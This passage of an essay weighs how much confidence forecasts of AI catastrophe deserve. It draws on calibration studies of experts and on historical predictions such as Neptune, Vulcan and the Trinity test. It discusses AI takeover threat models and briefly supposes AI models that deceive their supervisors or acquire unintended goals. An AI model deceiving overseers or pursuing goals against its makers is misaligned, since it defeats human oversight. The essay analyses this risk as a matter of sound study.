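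Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and that scientists can use the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the danger from large ones. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any allowance for errors in one's own model, such as the pessimist's 10 percent catch-all, can only be a guess.

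They don't think track records can help much either. They calculate that if a forecaster knew every true probability but never gave one below 1 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, with a common scoring rule, that she is worse than a colleague without this habit. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between 1 percent and one in a million. It matters much less for near-certainty, because a track record will quickly expose a forecaster who regularly says 95 percent when the true probability is 50 percent, at least on questions that get answered.

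Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about the risk are more likely to become forecasters or safety researchers. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. A reader replied in the comments that uncertainty works in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

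Another reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a restriction would do 1 unit of harm and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do 100. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, the restriction is worth having when 0.5 × 100 × p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 2 percent. A government that rejects the restriction because its harm outweighs its benefit is acting as if p were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may have other grounds for rejecting it, such as a duty to justify its rules with reasons the public can accept.

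The philosopher Adam Elga raises a similar objection to ranges. Suppose your probability of rain is a range from 10 to 80 percent. Somebody offers you a bet in which you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Together they guarantee you $5. But each bet looks bad at one end of your range, so you could turn down both. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together.

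Even if the objection succeeds, a decision only shows whether somebody's probability of catastrophe is above or below a threshold. Someone could accept the restriction with a probability of 3 percent or 95 percent. That difference matters for desperate measures. A plan that would itself end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time makes sense if the risk without it is 95 percent, but not if it is 70 percent. A range from 68 to 98 percent isn't precise enough to decide whether to try it.

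## How often are people right when they are more than 90 percent sure?

The allowances for error in these calculations, such as a 15 percent chance that an argument is flawed or a 10 percent catch-all, are guesses. Records of past judgments can make them less arbitrary, because researchers can count how many of the claims people made with great confidence were true. Calibration is psychologists' term for how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of their claims that are true.

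### Extreme odds

In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, the psychologists who ran the fault-tree experiments, published *Knowing with Certainty*, a study of people who feel almost sure. In one experiment, participants picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, which justifies odds of less than 3 to 1. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85 to 90 percent of the time, which justifies odds between about 6 to 1 and 9 to 1.

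Another group stayed overconfident even after the experimenters gave them a lecture on how odds work, so the problem probably wasn't just that people misunderstood odds. The experimenters also offered people bets based on their stated odds. In one group, 13 of 19 people accepted, although 12 percent of the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better were wrong.

Some of this overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists later found that much of it disappears when experimenters draw questions at random from a subject instead of choosing ones with surprising answers. Nobody knows whether questions about the future of AI have surprising answers.

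*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzes 63,130 judgments by military officers and civilian security officials, whose work involves judging uncertainty. The 1,894 participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the judgments were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the participants considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they considered 95 percent likely were true 62 percent.

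Friedman gave each official a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of them would have done better by always answering 50 percent. The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them.

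These quick survey answers measure intuition, so pessimists who have thought about alignment for twenty years are in a different position. But a little effort helped the officials only partly. Those who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't, which is a clear improvement but still worse than answering 50 percent to everything.

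The officials were also too ready to believe that a statement was true. Statements they rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, compared with 33 points for statements they rated at 90 percent. This bias could favor either side of the AI question, depending on whether people are judging the statement "AI will cause a catastrophe" or "humanity will keep control of AI".

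### Political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' predictions about real events for almost 20 years. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, for instance whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* reports that 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15 percent of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27 percent of the events they were sure would happen did not.

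*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses Tetlock's data, argues that critics of experts have exaggerated how bad these results were. Events that the experts called certain happened about five times as often as events they called nearly impossible, so the ratings carried information. But when one of these experts calls an event certain, that justifies at most about 73 percent confidence that it will happen.

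### Error bars in science

Scientists state how confident they are whenever they publish a measurement with its uncertainty. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) used the history of quantities such as the speed of light to check whether those uncertainties were large enough. They counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from an older one. If scientists had judged their errors correctly, and the errors followed the usual bell curve, this would have happened about 2 percent of the time.

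According to the blog Overcoming Bias, the study found that 7 percent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98 percent confidence intervals, when only 2 percent should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent. In the median set, the intervals implied odds of 49 to 1 that they contained the true value, but the results supported odds of only about 6 to 1.

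Forecasts did worse than measurements. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) discusses nearly 400 American government projections of energy demand in 1990, made only three to seven years ahead. In the curve that best fits the errors, almost half the outcomes are more than two standard deviations from the forecast, compared with about 5 percent in a bell curve. However, the forecasters published high and low values without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them, and the calculation assumes that they meant 68 percent.

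In the largest comparison, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty.

| Kind of measurement | Pairs more than 2 uncertainties apart | Pairs more than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
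| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In medicine, disagreements of more than two uncertainties are about four times as common as they should be, and disagreements of more than five are about 35,000 times as common. Both figures come from the same scientists and instruments. A moderately confident claim therefore needs a modest correction, but an extremely confident one can understate the chance of error by a factor of many thousands. If the same is true of judgments about AI, the 99.999999 percent that people attribute to Yampolskiy needs a far larger correction than an estimate of 95 percent.

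Large errors often come from something nobody thought to check. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, no one knew that electric current leaking from local railway lines was disturbing measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle. Bailey adds that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that shared expectations or methods influence them. Pessimists who have read each other's work for years may agree for similar reasons.

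### Groups with good records

Some people's 90 percent estimates can be trusted. Weather forecasters are well calibrated when they give the chance of rain, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to practice on many similar events with rapid feedback. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* also describes expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as well calibrated, and they too find out regularly whether they were right.

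Intelligence analysts can even be too cautious. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had written for policymakers over about six years. A typical forecast gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had been closer to 0 or 100 percent. The adjustment that improved accuracy most changes a forecast of 90 percent to about 99 percent.

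Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, but the scores stayed good when they included them with partial credit. The same researchers' follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts made in words such as "likely" and found the same caution. It also found no support for the idea that the forecasts did well because the topics were easy.

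Volunteers can also learn to forecast well. In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and his colleagues recruited members of the public for a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, the forecasters were overconfident by only 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1 point.

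The project's forecasters were less well calibrated at the top of the scale than on average. Moore and colleagues found that most of the overconfidence was in the most confident forecasts, and Friedman reports that events the forecasters considered 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for events they considered 80 percent likely, which happened 75 percent of the time. The project's best forecasters, the superforecasters, were considerably more accurate than its average member, but they too were answering questions that closed within months.

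Moore and colleagues say Tetlock's earlier experts lacked rewards for accuracy, training in probabilities, practice, and quick, clear feedback. Pessimists and moderates lack most of these when they estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, including practice, because there aren't many cases of superintelligence to forecast.

The effect of a longer time span is harder to judge. Mandel and Barnes found no difference between forecasts for the next six months and forecasts for six months to a year ahead. *Long range subjective probability* examines predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about slow changes over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead, at least on some questions about slow processes with well-known causes.

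### From a record to corrected odds

Suppose a forecaster has made forty claims at 95 percent, and 32 of them came true. She stated odds of 19 to 1, but her record at that level is 80 percent, or 4 to 1. Someone who knows only her record and her latest claim at 95 percent should give that claim 80 percent. The same step applied to the groups above gives the following results:

| Who | Stated confidence | Share that came true | Odds the record supports |
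|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 1977 study | 99% (100 to 1) | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Tetlock's experts | "Sure thing" | about 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Friedman's security officials | 95% | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Good Judgment Project forecasters | 95% | 85% | 5.7 to 1 |
| Physical measurements, median of seven sets | 98% | 86% | 6 to 1 |

Correcting a pessimist's estimate to match any of these records would lower it to 90 percent or less, but leave it far above the median AI researcher's 10 percent. Moderates can use evidence about overconfidence to argue against near-certainty, but they need other arguments for a low estimate.

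To correct a claim at a level where the forecaster has no record, Mandel and Barnes's method offers a formula:

corrected odds = (stated odds)ᵃ

An exponent a above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, and one below 1 makes them less extreme. The Canadian analysts needed 2.2, while the forecaster whose 19 to 1 should be 4 to 1 needs about 0.47. The formula lowers her 99 percent to just under 90 percent, and her 99.9 percent to about 96. She would have to say slightly more than 99 percent before anyone using her record could be 90 percent sure.

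A correction based on a person's moderate claims will leave her extreme ones too high if her exponent keeps falling as her confidence rises. In the Good Judgment Project, correcting 80 percent to 75 takes an exponent of about 0.8 on the odds, while correcting 95 percent to 85 takes about 0.6.

It also takes enough claims to reliably correct a person's stated confidence. Suppose she makes twenty claims at 95 percent confidence and four are wrong. That result is about 16 times as likely if she is really right 80 percent of the time as if she is right 95 percent of the time. But a person who is right 80 percent of the time will still make three or fewer errors in twenty claims about 41 percent of the time, and may then look well calibrated.

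### Forecasts about AI that have been resolved

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI, on average, a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

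Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three standard tests. The superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities between 7 and 20 percent, and the AI experts had given them between 21 and 44 percent. These errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong on all such questions. But they do show that people with excellent records in forecasting politics can do badly on a new subject.

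One of these questions gives pessimists some support. In 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8 percent. By Bayes' rule, the gold medal should at least double the odds that Yudkowsky better understood how fast AI would advance on such tasks. That is a small update compared with the factor of 81 needed to raise the median AI researcher's odds of catastrophe to near-certainty.

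Yudkowsky's record also includes worse forecasts. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel recalls that until about 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010, and expected it to cause human extinction by default. Yudkowsky was only about 20 then, and later changed many of his views. One old failure and one recent success are too few to calculate how much to adjust his forecasts.

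Forecasts of test scores are also relevant to only part of the pessimists' claim. Fast progress makes it more likely that somebody will build a superintelligence soon, and it may leave less time for alignment research. But the pessimists' conditional estimate depends mainly on whether a superintelligence would try to kill people, which we can't infer from the speed of progress. A fair test of that estimate would have pessimists and moderates forecast AI behavior they disagree about, such as how often a model trained with a given method will deceive its supervisors.

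### Which record applies?

Correcting a pessimist's estimate requires choosing a set of similar judgments, which statisticians call a reference class. One candidate is past predictions that the world was about to end. All of them failed, but this is weak evidence because, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued about the collider, nobody would be left to count one that came true. A second candidate is encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, which have often ended badly for the weaker side. A third is experts' warnings about the products of their own field, some of which were right.

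Each of these classes reflects a real feature of the case, but each gives a different answer. Broad classes include many cases that have little to do with AI, while narrow ones include hardly any cases. People in the field call it "reference class tennis" when each side responds to the other's class with one it prefers.

The confusion arises partly because the first two classes concern how often an event happens, while a correction for overconfidence concerns how often a type of judgment is right. The most relevant type here would be confident conclusions about technology that didn't exist yet, reached through long arguments without feedback along the way. Nobody has collected and scored a large set of these. Tetlock's experts and Friedman's officials are a closer match than weather forecasters, because they too had little feedback.

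Baruch Fischhoff points out in *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that an expert without a record could resemble either group, and he thinks people can't tell which until somebody keeps score. Until then, it seems reasonable to expect 95 percent claims about advanced AI to come true no more often than the Good Judgment Project forecasters' 95 percent claims, which came true only 85 percent of the time even though the forecasters had practice and feedback. A pessimist who wants her claims trusted more than that has to explain why her judgment about AI is better than theirs was about politics.

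She could reply, correctly, that calibration is a property of a set of judgments and doesn't determine the probability of any one of them. If we adjusted everyone's confidence to match the record of Tetlock's experts, a pessimist who called catastrophe certain would get 73 percent and an optimist who called it impossible would get 15 percent, for the same event. Each figure is sensible if we have heard only that one claim. Someone who has heard both claims and the arguments for them needs to judge the arguments too.

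People can also be well calibrated on one kind of question and not on another. Bailey found that the six national laboratories that had reported the most comparisons of physical standards, such as length and mass, gave nearly correct uncertainties for those standards. The same six did no better than other laboratories on chemical measurements, such as the amount of mercury in salmon. Likewise, a pessimist's good record on AI capabilities might not show that she is well calibrated about AI motives, and a poor record on politics might not show that she is badly calibrated about either.

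### Loud forecasters and timid crowds

The people who make extreme claims most often may not be the most reliable. In Friedman's survey, the most certain officials tended to be the least accurate. Suppose that 90 of 100 forecasters are careful. They say 95 percent on one question in ten, and 95 percent of those claims are true. The other ten are bold and say 95 percent on half of all questions, but only 65 percent of those claims are true. On a typical question, nine careful forecasters and five bold ones will say 95 percent. Only about 84 percent of these claims will be true, even though 90 of the 100 forecasters are perfectly calibrated. If journalists prefer to quote the bold ones, an even smaller share of the claims that readers see will be true.

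This is a reason to discount a stranger's claim, but it has less force when you know how the person usually behaves. A forecaster who rarely goes above 90 percent, and does so for AI catastrophe after years of study, looks more like one of the careful ninety. People who are extremely confident that catastrophe won't happen, such as LeCun, also benefit from the attention given to extreme claims.

Pessimists can point out that group forecasts are sometimes too cautious. In Edge (2015), Tetlock names an "extremizing algorithm", which moves a group's combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, as one of four main reasons for his team's success in the tournament. This can help when the members of a group have different pieces of evidence. Each is cautious because she knows she is missing some of it, but the group is missing much less. If ten people who have each seen a different clue all say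 70 percent, the right forecast may well be above 90 percent.

The method does little to strengthen the case of pessimists who have all read the same arguments, since their forecasts don't add separate evidence. Applied to everyone else's forecasts, it could even weaken that case. The usual version pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, and with the Canadian analysts' exponent of 2.2 it would turn the median AI researcher's 10 percent into 0.8 percent. But 50 percent is a strange starting point for an event like extinction. If researchers started from 1 percent and their evidence raised them to 10 percent, it multiplied their odds by 11. Raising that factor to the same power multiplies the odds by about 195 and gives 66 percent. Choosing between 0.8 and 66 percent requires knowing where the researchers started and how much of their evidence they share, and the surveys didn't cover either.

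## Has theory ever justified extreme confidence about an event without precedent?

Tetlock's experts were right only 73 percent of the time when they felt sure. An astronomer can still be nearly certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, because she has better reasons than they had. Pessimists about AI also claim to have better reasons than those experts. They can't point to earlier superintelligences, but they believe they understand enough about how AI systems acquire goals, and what very capable systems could do, to predict the outcome.

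### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares open their book by separating "easy calls" from "hard calls". A hard call depends on details nobody can work out, such as where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water. Easy calls include predicting that the cube will melt and that your lottery ticket will lose, whichever numbers you choose. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the book, quotes their explanation that "we know where almost all paths lead". They also give the example of the chess program Stockfish, which will beat you although you can't predict its moves. They think it is hard to say how a superintelligence would attack, but easy to say that it could defeat humanity and that it wouldn't dutifully serve its makers.

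Confidence that the ice cube will melt comes from a law of physics and from people having watched ice melt countless times. The molecules in a ten-gram cube and a glass of water at 80 degrees Celsius can be arranged in more ways with the ice melted than with it frozen, and the ratio is a number with roughly 10²³ digits. The remaining doubt comes from outside the physics, since somebody might take the cube out of the glass.

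We know how the lottery draw works. Its organizers try to make every combination equally likely, so if there are 300 million combinations, your ticket has one chance in 300 million. We can confidently predict that your ticket will lose without knowing the winning numbers, but only because we know so much about how they are drawn.

Chess players have a record of past games. The Elo rating system turns a difference of d rating points into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

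expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player with a 1,000-point rating lead has an expected score of about 0.997 per game. A lead of 2,000 points raises that to 0.99999, but few games between such unequal players exist to test the formula. The prediction also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If you remove enough of a chess program's pieces, a good human player will win.

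Chess is a fair comparison for the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but it doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence would want to, because programmers gave Stockfish the aim of winning. The lottery seems a closer match for that second claim, since pessimists argue that very few of the goals an AI might have would leave humans alive and in control. But an AI's goals aren't drawn at random. Training may or may not strongly favor goals close to the intended ones, and we can't determine whether it does by counting possible goals.

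Quirk makes a similar division. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to, and he complains that the comparison with physics suggests the kind of confidence people have in natural laws. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that easy calls can fail, citing Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a fall of about 10,000 metres when her plane broke up in 1972.

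### Neptune and Vulcan

Predictions about ice, lotteries and chess all have precedents. Astronomy offers a better test, because one astronomer twice used the same theory to announce a planet that nobody had identified.

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position from the drift. In June 1846 he gave a position that he thought was right to within 10 degrees, then refined it in August. Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, received a letter from him on September 23, searched that night, and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. A random guess along the band of sky where planets move would come that close about once in 180 tries.

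Le Verrier was also confident that the planet's average distance from the Sun was between 35 and 38 times the Earth's, but the true figure is about 30. His errors about its distance and mass partly cancelled each other, so they hardly affected the direction in which Galle had to look.

In 1859 Le Verrier applied the method to an unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit, about 38 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He suggested that one or more unseen bodies were circling closer to the Sun. That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him about a black dot he had seen crossing the Sun. Le Verrier visited the doctor, believed him, and calculated that the new planet went around the Sun in just under 20 days. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, during eclipses and on dates when Le Verrier expected it to cross the Sun. Some reported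 sightings, but nobody could confirm them. Le Verrier died in 1877 still believing in Vulcan. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the whole discrepancy, which modern measurements put at 43 arcseconds per century.

Newton's law is almost exact in the weak gravity where Uranus moves. Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun and the fastest, so its orbit departs from the law the most. Le Verrier couldn't have known about relativity, but he could have noticed that nobody had tested the law that precisely so close to the Sun. He could also have lowered his confidence each time astronomers failed to find the planet he had predicted inside Mercury's orbit.

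### The age of the Earth

Kelvin treated the Earth as a hot solid ball that had been cooling since its surface hardened. In 1862 he used the rate at which temperature rises with depth to calculate an age of about 98 million years, with a range of 20 to 400 million. By 1897 he had narrowed the range to between 20 and 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which is about 11 times his first upper limit and more than 100 times his later one.

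Besides leaving out radioactive heat, Kelvin mistakenly assumed that heat travels through the Earth's interior as slowly as it does through solid rock. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of his, pointed out that the same surface measurements could fit an age of billions of years if the deep interior carried heat outward more easily, but Kelvin did not accept the correction.

Kelvin believed he had an independent check, because his calculation of how long the Sun could have been shining gave a similar answer. But that calculation also left out nuclear physics. The Sun gets its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. In 1862 he had acknowledged that the Sun might have an energy source unknown to science, but his later figures made no allowance for one.

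### Could a bomb burn the air?

The best example of a theory ruling out an unprecedented catastrophe comes from the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Physicists had studied for three years whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. People who accuse AI companies of gambling with the world sometimes cite the test, and in the popular version the physicists went ahead while still thinking this might happen.

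At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could make the air so hot that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would make more of them fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Robert Oppenheimer travelled from Berkeley to discuss this with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, and that the two men concluded that more experiments were necessary. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, estimated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely.

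A year after Trinity, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

The reaction can spread only if this number is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that any two nuclei that collided with enough energy would fuse, and that every fusion would release as much usable energy as the most favorable of the likely reactions.

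Even on these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only at around 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. The report's summary, which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, says the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. The Trinity bomb was a sphere about 1.5 metres across, with a volume of less than 2 cubic metres.

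Bethe later remembered having no doubts. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said he had been completely certain at the time of the test and had worried only that the initiator, a part he had helped design, might not work.

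But these are memories from decades after a good outcome, and what physicists wrote at the time was a little less confident. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, says that Konopinski "demonstrated that it could not happen", but Konopinski's own report ends with a call for more research, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

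The only well-known probability comes from Compton. In a 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, since nobody could derive a probability from the physicists' analysis. Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and thought it was far too high.

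The physicists had calculated a ratio of energies. To turn that ratio into a probability of disaster, they would have needed to judge how likely their theory was to be wrong, and by how much.

Later work supported them. In the 1950s, measurements by scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less often than the report had assumed. This is better evidence than the Earth's survival, because the scientists could have found an alarming result and survived to report it. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains. Even then, only a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite it.

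Bethe's group was wrong about a closely related question. He told Horgan that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, and later found that this was very difficult. Soviet physicists studied whether fusion would spread along a tube of this fuel. *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012) reports that in their calculation the energy gained exactly equalled the energy lost, but one important coefficient could have been wrong by a factor of 1.5 or even 2. They were competent theorists using the right laws, but with no margin between gain and loss, they couldn't tell whether the fuel would burn.

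### Two bombs and a missing reaction

The Americans never fully tested the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, partly because they had too little enriched uranium to spare, but they also had good reasons to expect it to work. A gun inside the bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos had tested the gun with ordinary uranium and had brought enriched uranium close to its critical mass in the laboratory. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) describes how they revised their calculations of critical mass as their measurements improved. In May 1945 military planners allowed for a yield of 5 to 15 kilotons, and the bomb produced about 15.

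The same scientists did not trust the plutonium bomb without a test. It depended on explosives crushing a metal ball evenly from all sides, which was much harder than firing a gun. The planners' highest estimate of its yield in May was 5 kilotons, but the Trinity test in July gave about 20. So the scientists judged well which design needed a test, even though they badly underestimated its yield.

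Nine years later, bomb designers made their worst mistake soon after a great success. In 1952, the designers of Mike, the first large hydrogen bomb test, expected a yield of 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and got 10.4, according to Kunkle and Ristvet's official history, *Castle Bravo* (2013). For the 1954 Castle Bravo test, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives a predicted yield of 5 to 6 megatons, a slightly narrower range than Ord and his co-authors gave. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

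Mike had used liquid deuterium as fuel, while Bravo used a solid compound of deuterium and lithium. About 40 percent of that lithium was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains that the explosion's fast neutrons also made tritium from the rest of the lithium, which was lithium-7 and which the designers had neglected.

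About 665 islanders received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the cloud would have been large enough to contaminate inhabited islands even if the bomb had performed as designed, so the unexpected yield was not in itself the reason for the exposure.

### When theory earned extreme confidence

The successful predictions were numerical, left room for error, and relied on laws that people had already tested under similar conditions. Somebody could also check the result or its main assumptions in another way. The failed predictions lacked at least one of these four features.

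| Prediction | Laws tested in similar conditions? | What the theory predicted | Room for error | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune exists | Yes, on the other planets | A position in the sky | Several degrees | Telescope, on the first night |
| The air won't burn | Radiation yes, nitrogen fusion no | Energy loss exceeds production | Very large | Fusion measurements in the 1950s |
| The uranium bomb will explode | Yes, in the laboratory | Critical mass | Large for exploding, small for yield | Gun trials and near-critical experiments |
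| Vulcan exists | No, not so precisely so near the Sun | An orbit of just under 20 days | Little | Repeated searches, which failed |
| The Earth is young | No, not in the deep interior | 20 to 40 million years | A factor of two | The Sun's age, with a similar gap in the physics |
| Castle Bravo's yield | Mike's fuel yes, lithium-7 no | 5 to 6 megatons | Small | None for lithium-7 before the test |

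Precise numbers don't guarantee that a conclusion is right, since Kelvin had them and was still wrong. But they make it easier for other people to find mistakes and to work out how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails.

### How the argument for AI catastrophe compares

No tested law connects how engineers train an AI with what it would want once it became superintelligent. The pessimists' best substitute is the book's comparison with evolution. As Quirk explains, aliens watching our ancestors could hardly have predicted our taste for ice cream. But pessimists can reply that the aliens could have more easily predicted that intelligent animals shaped by evolution would end up caring about many things other than spreading their genes.

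Evolution shows that strong selection can produce goals that differ from what it selects for. But it is only one case, and eight billion humans are hardly a failure when measured by number of descendants. Evolution may also be too unlike AI training to support a confident prediction. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a reading list from a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, includes two critiques of the analogy, by Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope. One common objection is that evolution selected genes and each brain then learned on its own, while engineers adjust an AI's behavior directly. Castle Bravo differed from Mike much less than AI training differs from evolution, and that difference was enough to make the prediction badly wrong.

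Pessimists have no equation that yields a probability of catastrophe, but they can fairly reply that good predictions don't always need one. In one of the book's examples, somebody in 1975 could have predicted, without calculating anything, that future chess programs would stop throwing away their queens. That prediction was about ability, however. A chess program that throws away its queen loses, so its programmers had every reason to correct the fault and could see when they had succeeded. AI companies also have reasons to correct bad goals, but they may not be able to see whether an AI has them.

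The argument that a superintelligence could defeat humanity may have plenty of room for error, because the book defines superintelligence as smarter than all of humanity together. Nobody knows how much room for error there is in the argument that it would want to. The physicists of 1946 made their case convincing by choosing the assumptions least favorable to their own conclusion. A pessimist doing the same would have to choose assumptions that favor survival, such as that training usually produces roughly the intended goals and that engineers get clear warnings when it doesn't. If catastrophe still followed from those assumptions, the pessimist would have a strong argument, but nobody has shown that it does.

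Engineers should exaggerate a machine's dangers when deciding whether it is safe, as the physicists did, but the same exaggeration would make an estimate of the probability of disaster too high.

The hardest condition to meet is an independent check. By Bethe's account, Teller quickly accepted calculations that contradicted his own fear, and he later helped write the report rebutting it. After two decades of argument, well-informed people still disagree about AI. Pessimists attribute this to the gap between the weak systems that engineers can test and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. The physicists couldn't test whether an atmosphere would ignite either, but they could study nitrogen nuclei in an accelerator. AI researchers can study how training shapes the goals of weaker systems, though the results may not carry over to a superintelligence. Castle Bravo supports the pessimists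 on this point, because its designers misjudged it just after seeing a similar device work almost exactly as planned.

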